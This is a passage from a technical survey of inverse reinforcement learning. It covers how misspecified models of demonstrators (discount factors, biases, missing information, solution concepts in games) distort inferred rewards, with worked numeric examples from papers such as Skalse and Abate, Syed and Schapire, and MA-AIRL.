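Wrong assumptions about patience can cause much larger errors. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with discount factor 0.9 and β = 1 chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 two steps later. The later reward is worth 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 now, so the demonstrator waits about 65 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows β and the immediate reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.5 would explain the same behaviour by solving 0.25x = 1.62 for the later reward x, and so infer 6.48 instead of 2.

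When the delay is two steps, the errors cancel and the analyst predicts perfectly. If the delay falls to one step, the later reward is worth 1.8 to the demonstrator, but the analyst estimates 3.24 and wrongly expects the demonstrator to turn down an immediate reward of 2.5 for it. If the delay rises to four steps, the later reward is worth 1.31, but the analyst estimates 0.41 and wrongly expects the demonstrator to prefer an immediate reward of 1.

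The error in this example shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, and an analyst who assumed 0.89 would infer a reward of 2.05. With a delay of 50 steps instead of two, the same mistake would inflate the inferred reward by 75 per cent. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate wrote that nearly correct discount factors would presumably give similar rankings of policies. A year later they proved that this is not guaranteed. If the reward function can be anything, and actions have some influence on what happens next, then no behavioural model that is invariant to potential shaping is ε-robust to a wrong discount factor for any ε below 0.5, however small the mistake. All three standard models are invariant to potential shaping.

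Skalse and Abate explain why with an example in which an agent can go from a start state to an end state directly or take a detour through a middle state. They start with any reward function, add 0.9x to the reward for the first leg of the detour, and subtract x from the reward for the second leg. With a discount factor of 0.9 the two changes cancel, so a learner that assumes 0.9 cannot tell the new reward function from the old one. If the true discount factor is 0.89, the value of the detour rises by 0.9x − 0.89x = 0.01x. This increase is 1 when x = 100, and with a larger x it can outweigh everything else in the reward function.

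The analyst with the two delayed rewards avoided this problem because only one number was unknown. Restricting the possible rewards can therefore remove the problem. Skalse and Abate give an extreme case in which only a single transition carries any reward, so the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the restriction has to be true of the demonstrator, or it becomes another misspecification. The discount factor is also hard to get right, because published estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely. A parallel theorem covers wrong transition dynamics.

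### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They assume that the reward has a known form with unknown parameters θ, that exactly one value of θ fits best, and that the learner estimates θ by maximum likelihood. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and model error as the KL divergence of the learner's model from the demonstrator's policy.

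Their first result is still negative. When actions are continuous, for any data set there is a demonstrator whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, even though the demonstrator's policy is arbitrarily close to the learner's model in every state and every observed action is the demonstrator's most likely one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether low or high numbers give more reward. The true θ is close to 0, but the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The learner sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. Narrowing the interval brings the person's policy arbitrarily close to the learner's model.

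Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur at exactly the actions in the data. A very narrow interval also contains very little probability, so this person would hardly ever produce the observation that misleads the learner.

Their positive result requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in θ, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. In that case

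E‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where θ′ is the inferred parameter vector, θ* is the true one, and D is the KL divergence of the model from the demonstrator's policy at θ*, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. With unlimited data the reason is short. No parameters can beat the true policy's own log-likelihood, so moving from θ* to θ′ improves the learner's fit by at most D. The curvature means that parameters at distance d from the best fit lose at least cd²/2. Hence d² is at most 2D/c.

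The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the model's divergence to a quarter. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options whose values differ by at most 3, c is about 0.045. Even a small divergence of 0.01 then allows an error of about 0.67 in the difference between the two values.

For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound D by a multiple of the size of the mistake. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 7.3. A demonstrator that always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.39 from a model that gives all four actions equal probability. The bound shows that the error vanishes as the discount factors converge, but it is not very informative for mistakes of realistic size.

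The two groups' results are compatible. For the nearly indifferent bus drivers, mistaking +0.01 for −0.01 is an error of only 0.0004 in Hong and colleagues' squared measure, but the largest possible error in STARC. The discount theorem relies on many rewards fitting equally well, which Hong and colleagues rule out by assumption. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that nobody has established when strong concavity holds. Strong concavity fails in a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, where moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. Increasing θ therefore makes the agent first less likely to move up, then more likely.

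Their experiments support the hopeful view, at least for simple rewards. In three gridworlds, the learner had to infer how much a distant goal was worth compared with a nearer stopping point. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or discounted the future too heavily. In a spacecraft-landing game, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was from demonstrators that misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to play. In every case, small errors in the model of the demonstrator went with small errors in the inferred reward.

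Hong and colleagues also trained a policy to copy ten people playing the landing game. The policy often crashed before it had moved far enough sideways, because the players did not allow properly for gravity. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the copied policy, and the reward error fell as the share of copied play rose. The test is favourable because the series leads straight to the correct model and only one number is unknown, whereas a researcher who adds one realistic bias and leaves out another has no such series to follow.

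### Learning the biases along with the goals

If people's biases are hard to specify, a learner might try to infer them from the same behaviour it uses to infer goals, but behaviour alone doesn't separate the two. A Boltzmann-rational driver with reward R and rationality parameter β behaves exactly like a driver with reward −R and parameter −β, who wants the opposite and reliably chooses badly. A third explanation is that the driver has no goals and follows a fixed rule that matches the data.

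Favouring simple explanations doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because negating both the reward and the parameter adds almost no complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018. As Skalse and Abate summarise it, a learner that infers the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of data, and prefers pairs that are jointly simple, will always face degenerate solutions.

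An extra assumption can help distinguish between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. For example, requiring β to be positive rules out the driver who always chooses badly. Extra data can also help. If the learner knows from another source that a driver is late and wants to keep going, it can use that driver's choices to estimate how well wants translate into actions, then apply that estimate where the wants are unknown. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps, using demonstrations from similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team found this difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

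In a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan (also described by Hong and colleagues), a learner that knew how its demonstrator was irrational could infer the reward better than it could from an optimal demonstrator. This is plausible because optimal behaviour shows only which action is best, while the pattern of someone's mistakes can also show how much better it is than the alternatives.

### Options and information

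A learner can understand a demonstrator's reasoning perfectly and still be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. Suppose the customer's favourite café is closed on every day the learner watches, and the learner doesn't know this. It never sees her go there, so its maximum-likelihood estimate of the café's value is the lowest the learner allows. It still compares the other two cafés accurately, but it ranks her favourite last. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such mistakes in 2020, and Skalse and Abate report that the study found some of them catastrophic.

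The opposite mistake can be harmless. If the customer sometimes makes coffee at home without the learner knowing, the relative frequencies of her visits to different cafés are still informative, because under the Boltzmann model the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available.

The learner may also be wrong about what the demonstrator knew. The bus drivers who never noticed the car knew less than the learner assumed, but when the learner works from medical records, the doctor often knew more. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, standard IRL infers that B is better and treats a quarter of the decisions as mistakes.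 A machine that maximised the inferred reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who needed A.

We cannot tell from the records whether the doctors erred or had information that the records lack. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors were nearly optimal, and ask how much information must be missing for that to be true. They first fit a single reward function to all the recorded data. They then hold this function fixed and fit an adjustment to it for each patient, penalizing the adjustment's size so that one appears only where the shared reward function fails to explain the decisions. They use the average size of the adjustments to measure how much information may be missing.

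In simulated navigation tasks, where the researchers knew what they had hidden, the measure gave sensible results. It was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined a single turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when each turn depended on a separate fact. For intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, it was 13.7 when the learner was given only the time and 5.6 when it was given all the recorded variables. Adding only variables with little predictive value barely changed it.

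When the model used all the variables, adding the individual adjustments raised the share of clinicians' decisions it matched from 63 to 89 per cent. This is weak evidence that information was missing, because the method fits each adjustment to the same decisions it then explains. It would also attribute any mistakes by the clinicians to missing information.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Rather than modelling why a demonstrator falls short, a learner can assume only a limit on how far. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take this approach with several demonstrators who share the same true reward but have different skills. For each demonstrator k, the learner keeps every reward function r that satisfies

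max over d of r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k,

where d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, the maximum is over all achievable occupancy measures, and ε_k is the most the demonstrator could be losing. The learner then keeps only the rewards that pass for every demonstrator.

Suppose three options have non-negative rewards that sum to 1, and each demonstrator earns a reward within 0.1 of the best option's. If the only demonstrator always picks the first option, the other two could both have zero reward. If a second demonstrator always picks the second option, that option can't have zero reward, because both chosen options must be within 0.1 of the best.

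Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible rewards, provided the stated limits are true. They also show that the learner can recover rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy, as long as the demonstrators' constraints together exclude the other rewards. In a gridworld with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one, the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do most often, and most of them missed most of the shortcuts.

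The researchers ran a similar test with a small language model and five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The approach depends on the limits ε_k, because a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and the data rule out very little if all the limits are high. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but this requires some other way to recognise good performance. Even correct limits do not rule out a constant reward, so the learner also needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues choose a reward that separates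 the demonstrators as far as possible from a policy known to be bad.

### Demonstrators who affect one another

All these results concern a single demonstrator in a fixed environment or, in Kim and colleagues' case, several demonstrators who never interact. The negative results carry over to Markov games, because a single demonstrator is the special case in which the other agents have no influence. A method that was reliable in every game would therefore also have to be reliable for one demonstrator. The confusion between biases and goals gets worse, because it arises separately for each agent. For each of two Boltzmann-rational drivers, the learner can reverse the signs of the reward and the rationality parameter together without changing the predicted behaviour, which gives four explanations of the same traffic.

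The positive results carry over only if the other agents' policies stay fixed and the learner knows them. Each driver's transition dynamics then include the rest of the traffic. A wrong β still does not harm the ranking of that driver's policies, and Hong and colleagues' bound applies if its conditions hold. But suppose a learner infers a bus driver's reward from encounters with cars that always give way, then uses it to predict what the driver will do among cars that don't. The change in the cars' behaviour changes the bus driver's transition dynamics, so even a reward that ranked every policy correctly in the old traffic may rank them wrongly in the new. A learner can try to avoid this by modelling all the drivers at once, but it must then assume how their choices fit together, for example that they form a Nash equilibrium, and that assumption can also be wrong.

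## Taking the worst case over unknown rewards

A learner that only needs to perform as well as the demonstrator can look for a policy that does at least as well under every reward function it considers possible, without working out why the demonstrator acted as it did. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) sets up this search as a game and does not require the demonstrator to be optimal or even competent.

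### A game over reward weights

Syed and Schapire assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. The learner does not know the weights w, but it knows that they are non-negative and sum to one. Let μ(π) be the feature totals of policy π, meaning the average discounted sum of each feature, and let μ_E be the demonstrator's totals. The value of π is then w·μ(π). The learner chooses a policy, an imaginary adversary chooses the weights, and the learner's payoff is its advantage over the demonstrator:

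v* = max over π of min over w of w·(μ(π) − μ_E).

The game is zero-sum, because the adversary loses whatever the learner gains.

Suppose the two features are speed and space, where space means the gap a car keeps from other vehicles. The demonstrator's totals are (0.6, 0.4). The learner can copy the demonstrator, use a fast policy, or use a careful policy.

| Policy | Speed | Space | Advantage if only speed matters | Advantage if only space matters |
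|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Equal mixture | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The mixture picks one of the two policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. If speed has weight w and space has weight 1 − w, its advantage is 0.1w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1, whatever w is. The learner cannot guarantee more than this, because an adversary that weights the features equally limits every option to 0.1 or less.

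The guarantee applies to the mixture's average performance. The mixture picks the careful policy half the time, and if only speed matters, that policy does worse than the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee on its own, but the learner can't tell which one without knowing the reward weights.

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the adversary has to choose the weights first. The learner can then use a policy that is optimal for those weights, and no demonstrator can do better than an optimal policy.

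To do better than the demonstrator, the learner must know which features are good. If it is unsure, Syed and Schapire advise adding a negated copy of each feature. The adversary can then penalise extra speed or space as well as a lack of it, so the equal mixture has a worst case of −0.1. The value of the game falls to zero, and the learner does best by matching the demonstrator's totals exactly. Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm (2004) always aimed for this match, so it copied a bad demonstrator's performance as closely as a good one's.

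### Solving the game by repeated play

In a problem with 20 states and four actions, there are about a trillion deterministic policies, too many to list in a table. Syed and Schapire instead use a multiplicative-weights algorithm, which needs only one policy at a time:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find an optimal policy for the current weights, by ordinary planning.
3. Compute that policy's feature totals and subtract the demonstrator's.
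4. Multiply each feature's weight by a constant between 0 and 1, raised to the power of the learner's rescaled advantage on that feature. Then divide by the sum, so that the weights again add up to one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, and return a mixture that picks each of the T policies with equal probability.

Step 4 increases the relative weight of the features on which the learner did worst. In the driving example, the fast and careful policies tie in the first round. Suppose the learner picks the fast one. With a constant of 1/2 and no rescaling, the weight on speed drops from 0.5 to 0.43. The careful policy is now worth 0.13 more than the demonstrator's and the fast one 0.07 more, so the learner switches to the careful one, and the next update returns the weights to 0.5 each. The learner keeps alternating, and after any even number of rounds it has an equal mixture of the two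 policies.

With k features, m demonstrations and a discount factor γ, Syed and Schapire prove that the mixture's value is at least the demonstrator's value plus v* − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

T ≥ 9 ln k / [2(ε′(1 − γ))²] and m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))².

Here ε is 3ε′ plus allowances for inexact planning, inexact feature totals, demonstrations of limited length, and a reward that the features cannot express exactly. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are three features, each between −1 and 1, so values lie between −10 and 10. If the allowances are zero, 4,450 rounds and about 8,600 demonstrations are enough to guarantee an ε of 1 with 95 per cent probability. With 300 features, the number of demonstrations only roughly doubles, to 16,900.

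Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a simple driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced this rate, while the game-playing learner drove just as fast but had only 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The game-playing learner drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

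The learner can also play without a demonstrator, by setting μ_E to zero and maximising its worst-case value. In the simulator it then drove at medium speed without collisions. It crashed more often when it had watched the fast demonstrator, probably because it had to keep up with that demonstrator in case the reward depended only on speed.

### Maximum entropy as a cautious forecast

A learner that wants to predict the demonstrator can also prepare for the worst case. A common measure of a forecast's error is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the action actually taken. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, consider a learner that knows the transition dynamics and the demonstrator's feature totals, but nothing else about its policy. They prove that the maximum causal entropy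 policy with those totals is the forecast P that achieves

min over P of max over π of E_π[−Σ_t ln P(a_t | s_t)],

where π ranges over every policy with the same totals.

In a one-step example, bus drivers can slow down, hold their speed or speed up, which changes their speed by −1, 0 or +1. The learner knows only that the average change is zero. The maximum-entropy forecast gives each action a probability of one third, and its expected loss is ln 3, about 1.10, whatever the drivers do. A forecast of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 has an expected loss of 0.69 if every driver holds speed, but 1.39 if half slow down and half speed up. No forecast can guarantee an expected loss below 1.10, because the drivers may be choosing each action a third of the time.

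The same reasoning works in longer problems. The log probabilities that the maximum causal entropy policy gives to actions, summed over time, have the same average under every policy with the right feature totals, provided the learner has the right dynamics.

This justifies the maximum causal entropy model however demonstrators really choose, because the forecast's guarantee holds for any demonstrator with the observed totals. But the guarantee covers only log loss in the original environment, and the fitted weights may still misrepresent what the demonstrator wants. Leaving out a feature does less harm here than in the apprenticeship game. The demonstrator's policy still has the observed totals, so the bound holds, but the forecast is vaguer than it would be with the feature included.

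Ziebart and colleagues also tested the method for learning to act, using five noisy demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. A controller optimised for the fitted cost function did better than the demonstrations under the true cost. The true cost had the quadratic form that the method assumed, so the assumed class of rewards was correct in this test.

### When the game gives the maximum-likelihood answer

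Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a game that combines unknown rewards with entropy. If d_π and d_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator, the problem is

min over r of max over π of [r·(d_π − d_E) + αH(π)],

where H(π) is the total entropy of the policy's choices over a fixed number of steps. For each reward r, the inner maximum shows how much better a learner could do than the demonstrator, counting the bonus for entropy. Min-max IRL selects the reward that makes this number smallest.

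Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with unlimited data, this is the same reward that maximum likelihood selects under the maximum causal entropy model. The two methods also agree on any finite data set if the dynamics are deterministic, but they can disagree if the dynamics are random, because min-max IRL treats the demonstrator's good or bad luck as evidence about its reward.

Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between waiting and trying to merge, and half of all attempts succeed. In ten choices, the driver tries six times and succeeds four times. Maximum likelihood fits the choices, so it estimates that the driver tries 60 per cent of the time. Min-max IRL fits the number of successes, so it estimates 80 per cent, the rate at which four successes in ten choices would be expected. With α = 1 and a reward only for success, the estimated reward for a successful merge is 0.81 under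 maximum likelihood and 2.77 under min-max IRL. The gap closes with more data, as the observed success rate approaches one half.

In return, min-max IRL has a convex objective when rewards are linear in the features, so a search that keeps improving the fit will not get stuck at a poor solution. The maximum likelihood objective is not convex in general when the dynamics are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in that case.

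The paper's main results concern how fast min-max IRL learns, assuming linear rewards, a fixed α, and features for which different weights always produce different behaviour. Once the number of demonstrations n is large enough, two errors shrink in proportion to 1/n. One is the squared error in the weights, which counts more for weights that affect behaviour strongly. The other is the excess KL divergence, which measures how much worse the learner predicts whole trajectories than the best reward in the class would. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank like 1/√n, so cutting the bound to a tenth took a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times. If the model is correct and the dynamics are deterministic, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights, apart from logarithmic factors.

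The guarantee still holds under misspecification, but it then has two parts:

D(demonstrator ‖ learner) ≤ D(demonstrator ‖ best reward in the class) + (a term of order 1/n),

up to constant factors. More data removes only the second term, so the learner approaches the KL projection of the demonstrator onto its model, however poor that projection is. Suppose the first term is 0.2. That would allow the learner to crash on 18 per cent of drives even if the demonstrator never crashed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that performance bounds derived from such a divergence may be vacuous.

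They also prove a bound on performance that avoids the divergence altogether. If the true reward belongs to the class, the learner's shortfall is at most

αΔ_H + 2Δ_n,

where Δ_H is the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies, and Δ_n is the largest sampling error in the demonstrator's total reward for any reward in the class. Nothing here requires the demonstrator to be optimal or to follow the maximum causal entropy model. The demonstrator can have any bias at all, provided that the features describe the true reward.

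The drawback is a slower rate, because Δ_n shrinks only like 1/√n. The entropy bonus also makes the learner act more randomly than it should. Over ten steps with four actions per step and α = 0.1, this can reduce total reward by up to 1.39, so α has to shrink as the amount of data grows.

### Outside the adversary's control

In all these games the adversary controls only the reward weights on the listed features. Suppose passengers also care about a smooth ride, which the list omits. The demonstrator scores 0.5 for smoothness, and the fast and careful policies both score 0.1. If the true weights are 0.35 each for speed and space and 0.3 for smoothness, the equal mixture gains 0.07 on speed and space together but loses 0.12 on smoothness. It therefore scores 0.05 below the demonstrator, although its guaranteed advantage in the game was 0.1.

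Syed and Schapire's bound allows for such omissions. If the best weighted sum of the features differs from the true reward by up to ε_R in any state, the guarantee weakens by 2ε_R/(1 − γ), however many demonstrations the learner has. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 per state weakens it by 1. The learner can reduce this risk by listing more features, but each added feature gives the adversary another option. With smoothness on the list, neither new policy is safe, and the learner's best choice is to copy the demonstrator.

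The game also relies on the learner to predict what its own policies would do. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe a driver who sees the brake lights of the car in front and accelerates exactly when that car is not slowing down. The recorded data leave out the brake lights, and in them accelerating and holding back both lead to a good outcome every time. The learner therefore calculates that any policy will match the driver. If the car in front slows down half the time, a learner that always accelerates earns half the driver's reward. No choice of weights would have revealed the error. Bareinboim and colleagues give a test for whether imitation is safe, based on a diagram of which variables affect which, and this example fails it.

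When the learner doesn't know the dynamics but the records are complete, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating transitions only for actions that the demonstrator took often in a given state. The learner assumes that any other action leads to a dead state. This assumption is a limited worst case over dynamics, and it keeps the learner close to behaviour it has seen.

Other agents cause a similar problem, because the feature totals are correct only if those agents behave as they did around the demonstrator. If other drivers close in on the fast car, its totals might fall from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.8, 0). The equal mixture would then give (0.65, 0.35), which is worse than the demonstrator if only space matters.

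Ziebart and colleagues show that the maximum causal entropy method still works for one agent in a Markov game if the learner knows the others' policies. When the learner has to infer everyone's policy at once, the problem either stops being convex or requires the agents to share a reward function. They therefore fitted one agent at a time, which may not find the best solution. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) proposes a later method that makes the problem convex again and minimises worst-case log loss for the agents' joint actions. But it assumes that the agents are in a correlated equilibrium, meaning that none could gain by departing from its part in a jointly randomised plan.

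## Inferring payoffs when the players may not be in equilibrium

In inverse game theory, a learner looks for payoffs that would make the observed joint play an equilibrium. To do this, it must assume a solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium, which specifies how the players' choices relate to one another. The solution concept plays the same role for a group as a behavioural model does for a single demonstrator. A learner that assumes the wrong solution concept can infer the wrong payoffs even from a perfect record of play.

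### Two readings of the same play

Suppose a row player chooses Up or Down while a column player chooses Left or Right. The row player earns x at (Up, Left), 1 at (Down, Right) and nothing otherwise. A learner that knows everything except x sees the column player choose Left 25 per cent of the time and the row player choose Up 60 per cent of the time. On average, Up earns the row player 0.25x and Down earns 0.75.

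In a Nash equilibrium, a player mixes two actions only if they are equally good, so 0.25x = 0.75 and x = 3. Replacing the 60 per cent with any other mixture of Up and Down would give the same answer, because the learner infers the row player's payoff entirely from what the column player does.

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player is Boltzmann-rational against the others' actual play, mistakes included. The row player's odds of choosing Up are then

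P(Up) / P(Down) = exp(β(0.25x − 0.75)).

The observed odds are 1.5, so with β = 1 the advantage of Up is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and x is about 4.62. With β = 5, x would be about 3.32, and it approaches 3 as β grows. The estimate now also depends on the row player's own choices. If the row player had chosen Up 40 per cent of the time, the estimate with β = 1 would be about 1.38.

Both readings fit the record perfectly, but they predict different responses to a change. Suppose the payoff at (Down, Right) rises from 1 to 1.5 and the column player carries on as before. The learner that assumed Nash equilibrium predicts that the row player will switch completely to Down. The learner that assumed quantal response predicts that the row player will play Up about 51 per cent of the time.

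### What one equilibrium leaves open

Even under the right solution concept, many payoffs usually fit. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the whole set of them, called the feasible reward set, for Markov games. Suppose the learner observes a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Wherever the other agents keep to their equilibrium actions, agent i's reward must have the form

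R_i(s, a) = V_i(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′) − A_i(s, a).

Here P is the transition dynamics, and V_i can be any function of the state. Potential shaping creates the same freedom for a single agent. A_i is what agent i loses by deviating, so it is zero for the equilibrium action and at least zero for every other action.

The equilibrium condition doesn't restrict agent i's reward where another agent deviates. (Freihaut and Ramponi's printed formula does restrict it there, but their example doesn't.) With two agents and ten actions each, a state has 100 joint actions, and the condition restricts an agent's reward at only ten of them. With three agents, it restricts the reward at ten out of 1,000.

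Their example is the stag hunt. In the version used earlier, two hunters who both go for stag get 4 each, a hare hunter gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A learner that sees both hunt stag learns only that each prefers stag when the other hunts it. Freihaut and Ramponi give two other games that fit equally well:

| | Both hunt stag | One hunts stag, one hare | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|
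| Game A | 2 each | 0 each | −1 each |
| Game B | 2 each | −1 for the stag hunter, 2 for the hare hunter | −10 each |

In Game A, stag is best whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. In Game B, it is also an equilibrium for one hunter to hunt stag and the other hare. If a planner inferred Game B and chose that equilibrium, the stag hunter would get nothing in the real game and could gain 3 by switching to hare.

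This problem does not arise with a single agent, because all the optimal policies for a given reward function have the same value. In a game, different equilibria can have different values, so a learner may recover a reward function that is consistent with the observed play and then compute the wrong equilibrium from it. Seeing more than one equilibrium helps. If the learner also observes pairs who both hunt hare, it can infer that hare is at least as good as stag against a hare hunter, which rules out both Game A and Game B.

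Freihaut and Ramponi propose adding an entropy bonus to each agent's reward, which turns Nash equilibrium into quantal response equilibrium. Inequalities between payoffs then become equations, because the frequency of each action shows how much better or worse it is than the others. Contrary to their claim, the bonus does not always make the equilibrium unique. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each gets 1 if they choose matching sides and 0 otherwise. With β = 3 there are three quantal response equilibria, in which both drivers choose the first side about 93, 50 or 7 per cent of the time. The game has multiple equilibria whenever β is above 2. The learner can still use the equations, since they involve only the play it observed, but it can't be sure which equilibrium the drivers would reach in a new situation.

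### How much data the feasible set requires

In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) ask how many rounds a learner must watch to estimate the feasible set itself. Two players, each with n actions, draw their actions independently from fixed mixed strategies. The learner must return a set within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The distance between two sets is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set.

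If the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium, no finite number of rounds is enough in general. In the game with the unknown x, a row player who always chooses Up is consistent with any x of at least 3, but one who chooses Down once in a thousand rounds is consistent only with x = 3. The learner needs about 3,000 rounds for a 95 per cent chance of seeing Down at least once, and more if Down is rarer. Barbara and colleagues prove the general result with a similar pair of strategies.

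The problem becomes solvable if the learner knows that every action in use has at least some probability π_min. Up to a constant factor, the number of rounds required is then

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use at all, and the second is the number needed to measure how often they use them. For 95 per cent confidence, the first term is about 300 when π_min is 1 per cent and about 3,000 when it is 0.1 per cent. Markov games can need far more data. Freihaut and Ramponi assume the learner can query a simulator for any state and joint action, and their bound on the number of queries is proportional to the number of joint actions. If each agent has five actions, there are 25 joint actions for two agents and almost ten million for ten.

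The learner can instead assume an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than α by deviating. If α = 0.05 in the example, x can be anywhere from 2.67 to 3.5. The sudden jump also disappears. When the row player chooses Down with a small probability π, the upper limit on x is 3 + 4α/π, which rises smoothly as π falls.

When α is small, this limit is very sensitive to π, and Barbara and colleagues show that the amount of data needed must grow with 1/α. The error bounds they describe imply about (n + ln(1/δ)) / (αε²) rounds, whereas a standard argument would give 1/α² in place of 1/α. With α = 0.01, that factor is 100 instead of 10,000.

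With a large α, the learner needs less data but is left with a wider range of possible payoffs. If the true x is 4.62 and the row player follows quantal response, it loses about 0.16 per round compared with always choosing Up. A learner that allows for a loss this large can only conclude that x is between about 1.9 and 4.6.

### MA-AIRL and its solution concept

For large games with unknown dynamics, researchers have usually sought a single reward function per agent instead of the whole set that could explain the observed play. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced an influential early method, MA-AIRL. Quantal response equilibrium was inconvenient for this method because it defines the players' strategies only as the solution to simultaneous equations, which left no formula for the probability of the observed play.

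Yu and colleagues therefore introduced a new solution concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a hypothetical process, players take turns revising their actions, and each one sees the others' current actions and picks a new action by the Boltzmann rule. The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions that this process produces. To fit rewards, they maximise a pseudolikelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of each player's action given everyone else's.

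This gives a third answer for the game with the unknown x. The payoff x matters only when the column player chooses Left, and in those rounds the row player chose Up 60 per cent of the time. With β = 1, x must be ln 1.5, or about 0.41. This time the record does contain evidence against the fitted model, which predicts that the row player will choose Up only 27 per cent of the time when the column player chooses Right. The true figure is again 60 per cent, because the players cannot see each other's moves.

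In practice, MA-AIRL trains two components for each agent. A policy tries to imitate the demonstrator, while a discriminator tries to tell demonstrated actions from imitated ones. The discriminator gives an action the probability

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q)

of having come from the demonstrator, where q is the probability that the policy gives the action and f is a learned function. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, D should be one half everywhere, so f has to equal ln q. It then shows how good each action is relative to the alternatives. Yu and colleagues also split f into a reward and a potential-shaping term, to separate the reward from some of the ambiguity.

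They tested the method on small simulated tasks, using demonstrators trained on known rewards. In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, the demonstrators scored −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5, an earlier imitation method, MA-GAIL, −52.8, and random play −391. In a contest between an agent seeking a target and an adversary trying to block it, target-seeking agents trained by either method scored about as well as the demonstrator against the original adversary. MA-AIRL's adversary was the most effective, holding the demonstrator to −7.37, compared with −6.92 for MA-GAIL's adversary and −6.80 for the original, with a reported spread of about 0.3 in each score. The rewards MA-AIRL inferred in that contest had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the true ones (0.91 for the adversary but only 0.53 for the agent seeking the target), compared with an average of 0.54 for MA-GAIL. These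 figures come from the same tasks as the demonstrations, so they provide little evidence about whether the rewards would transfer to other partners.

### Minimising the gains from deviating

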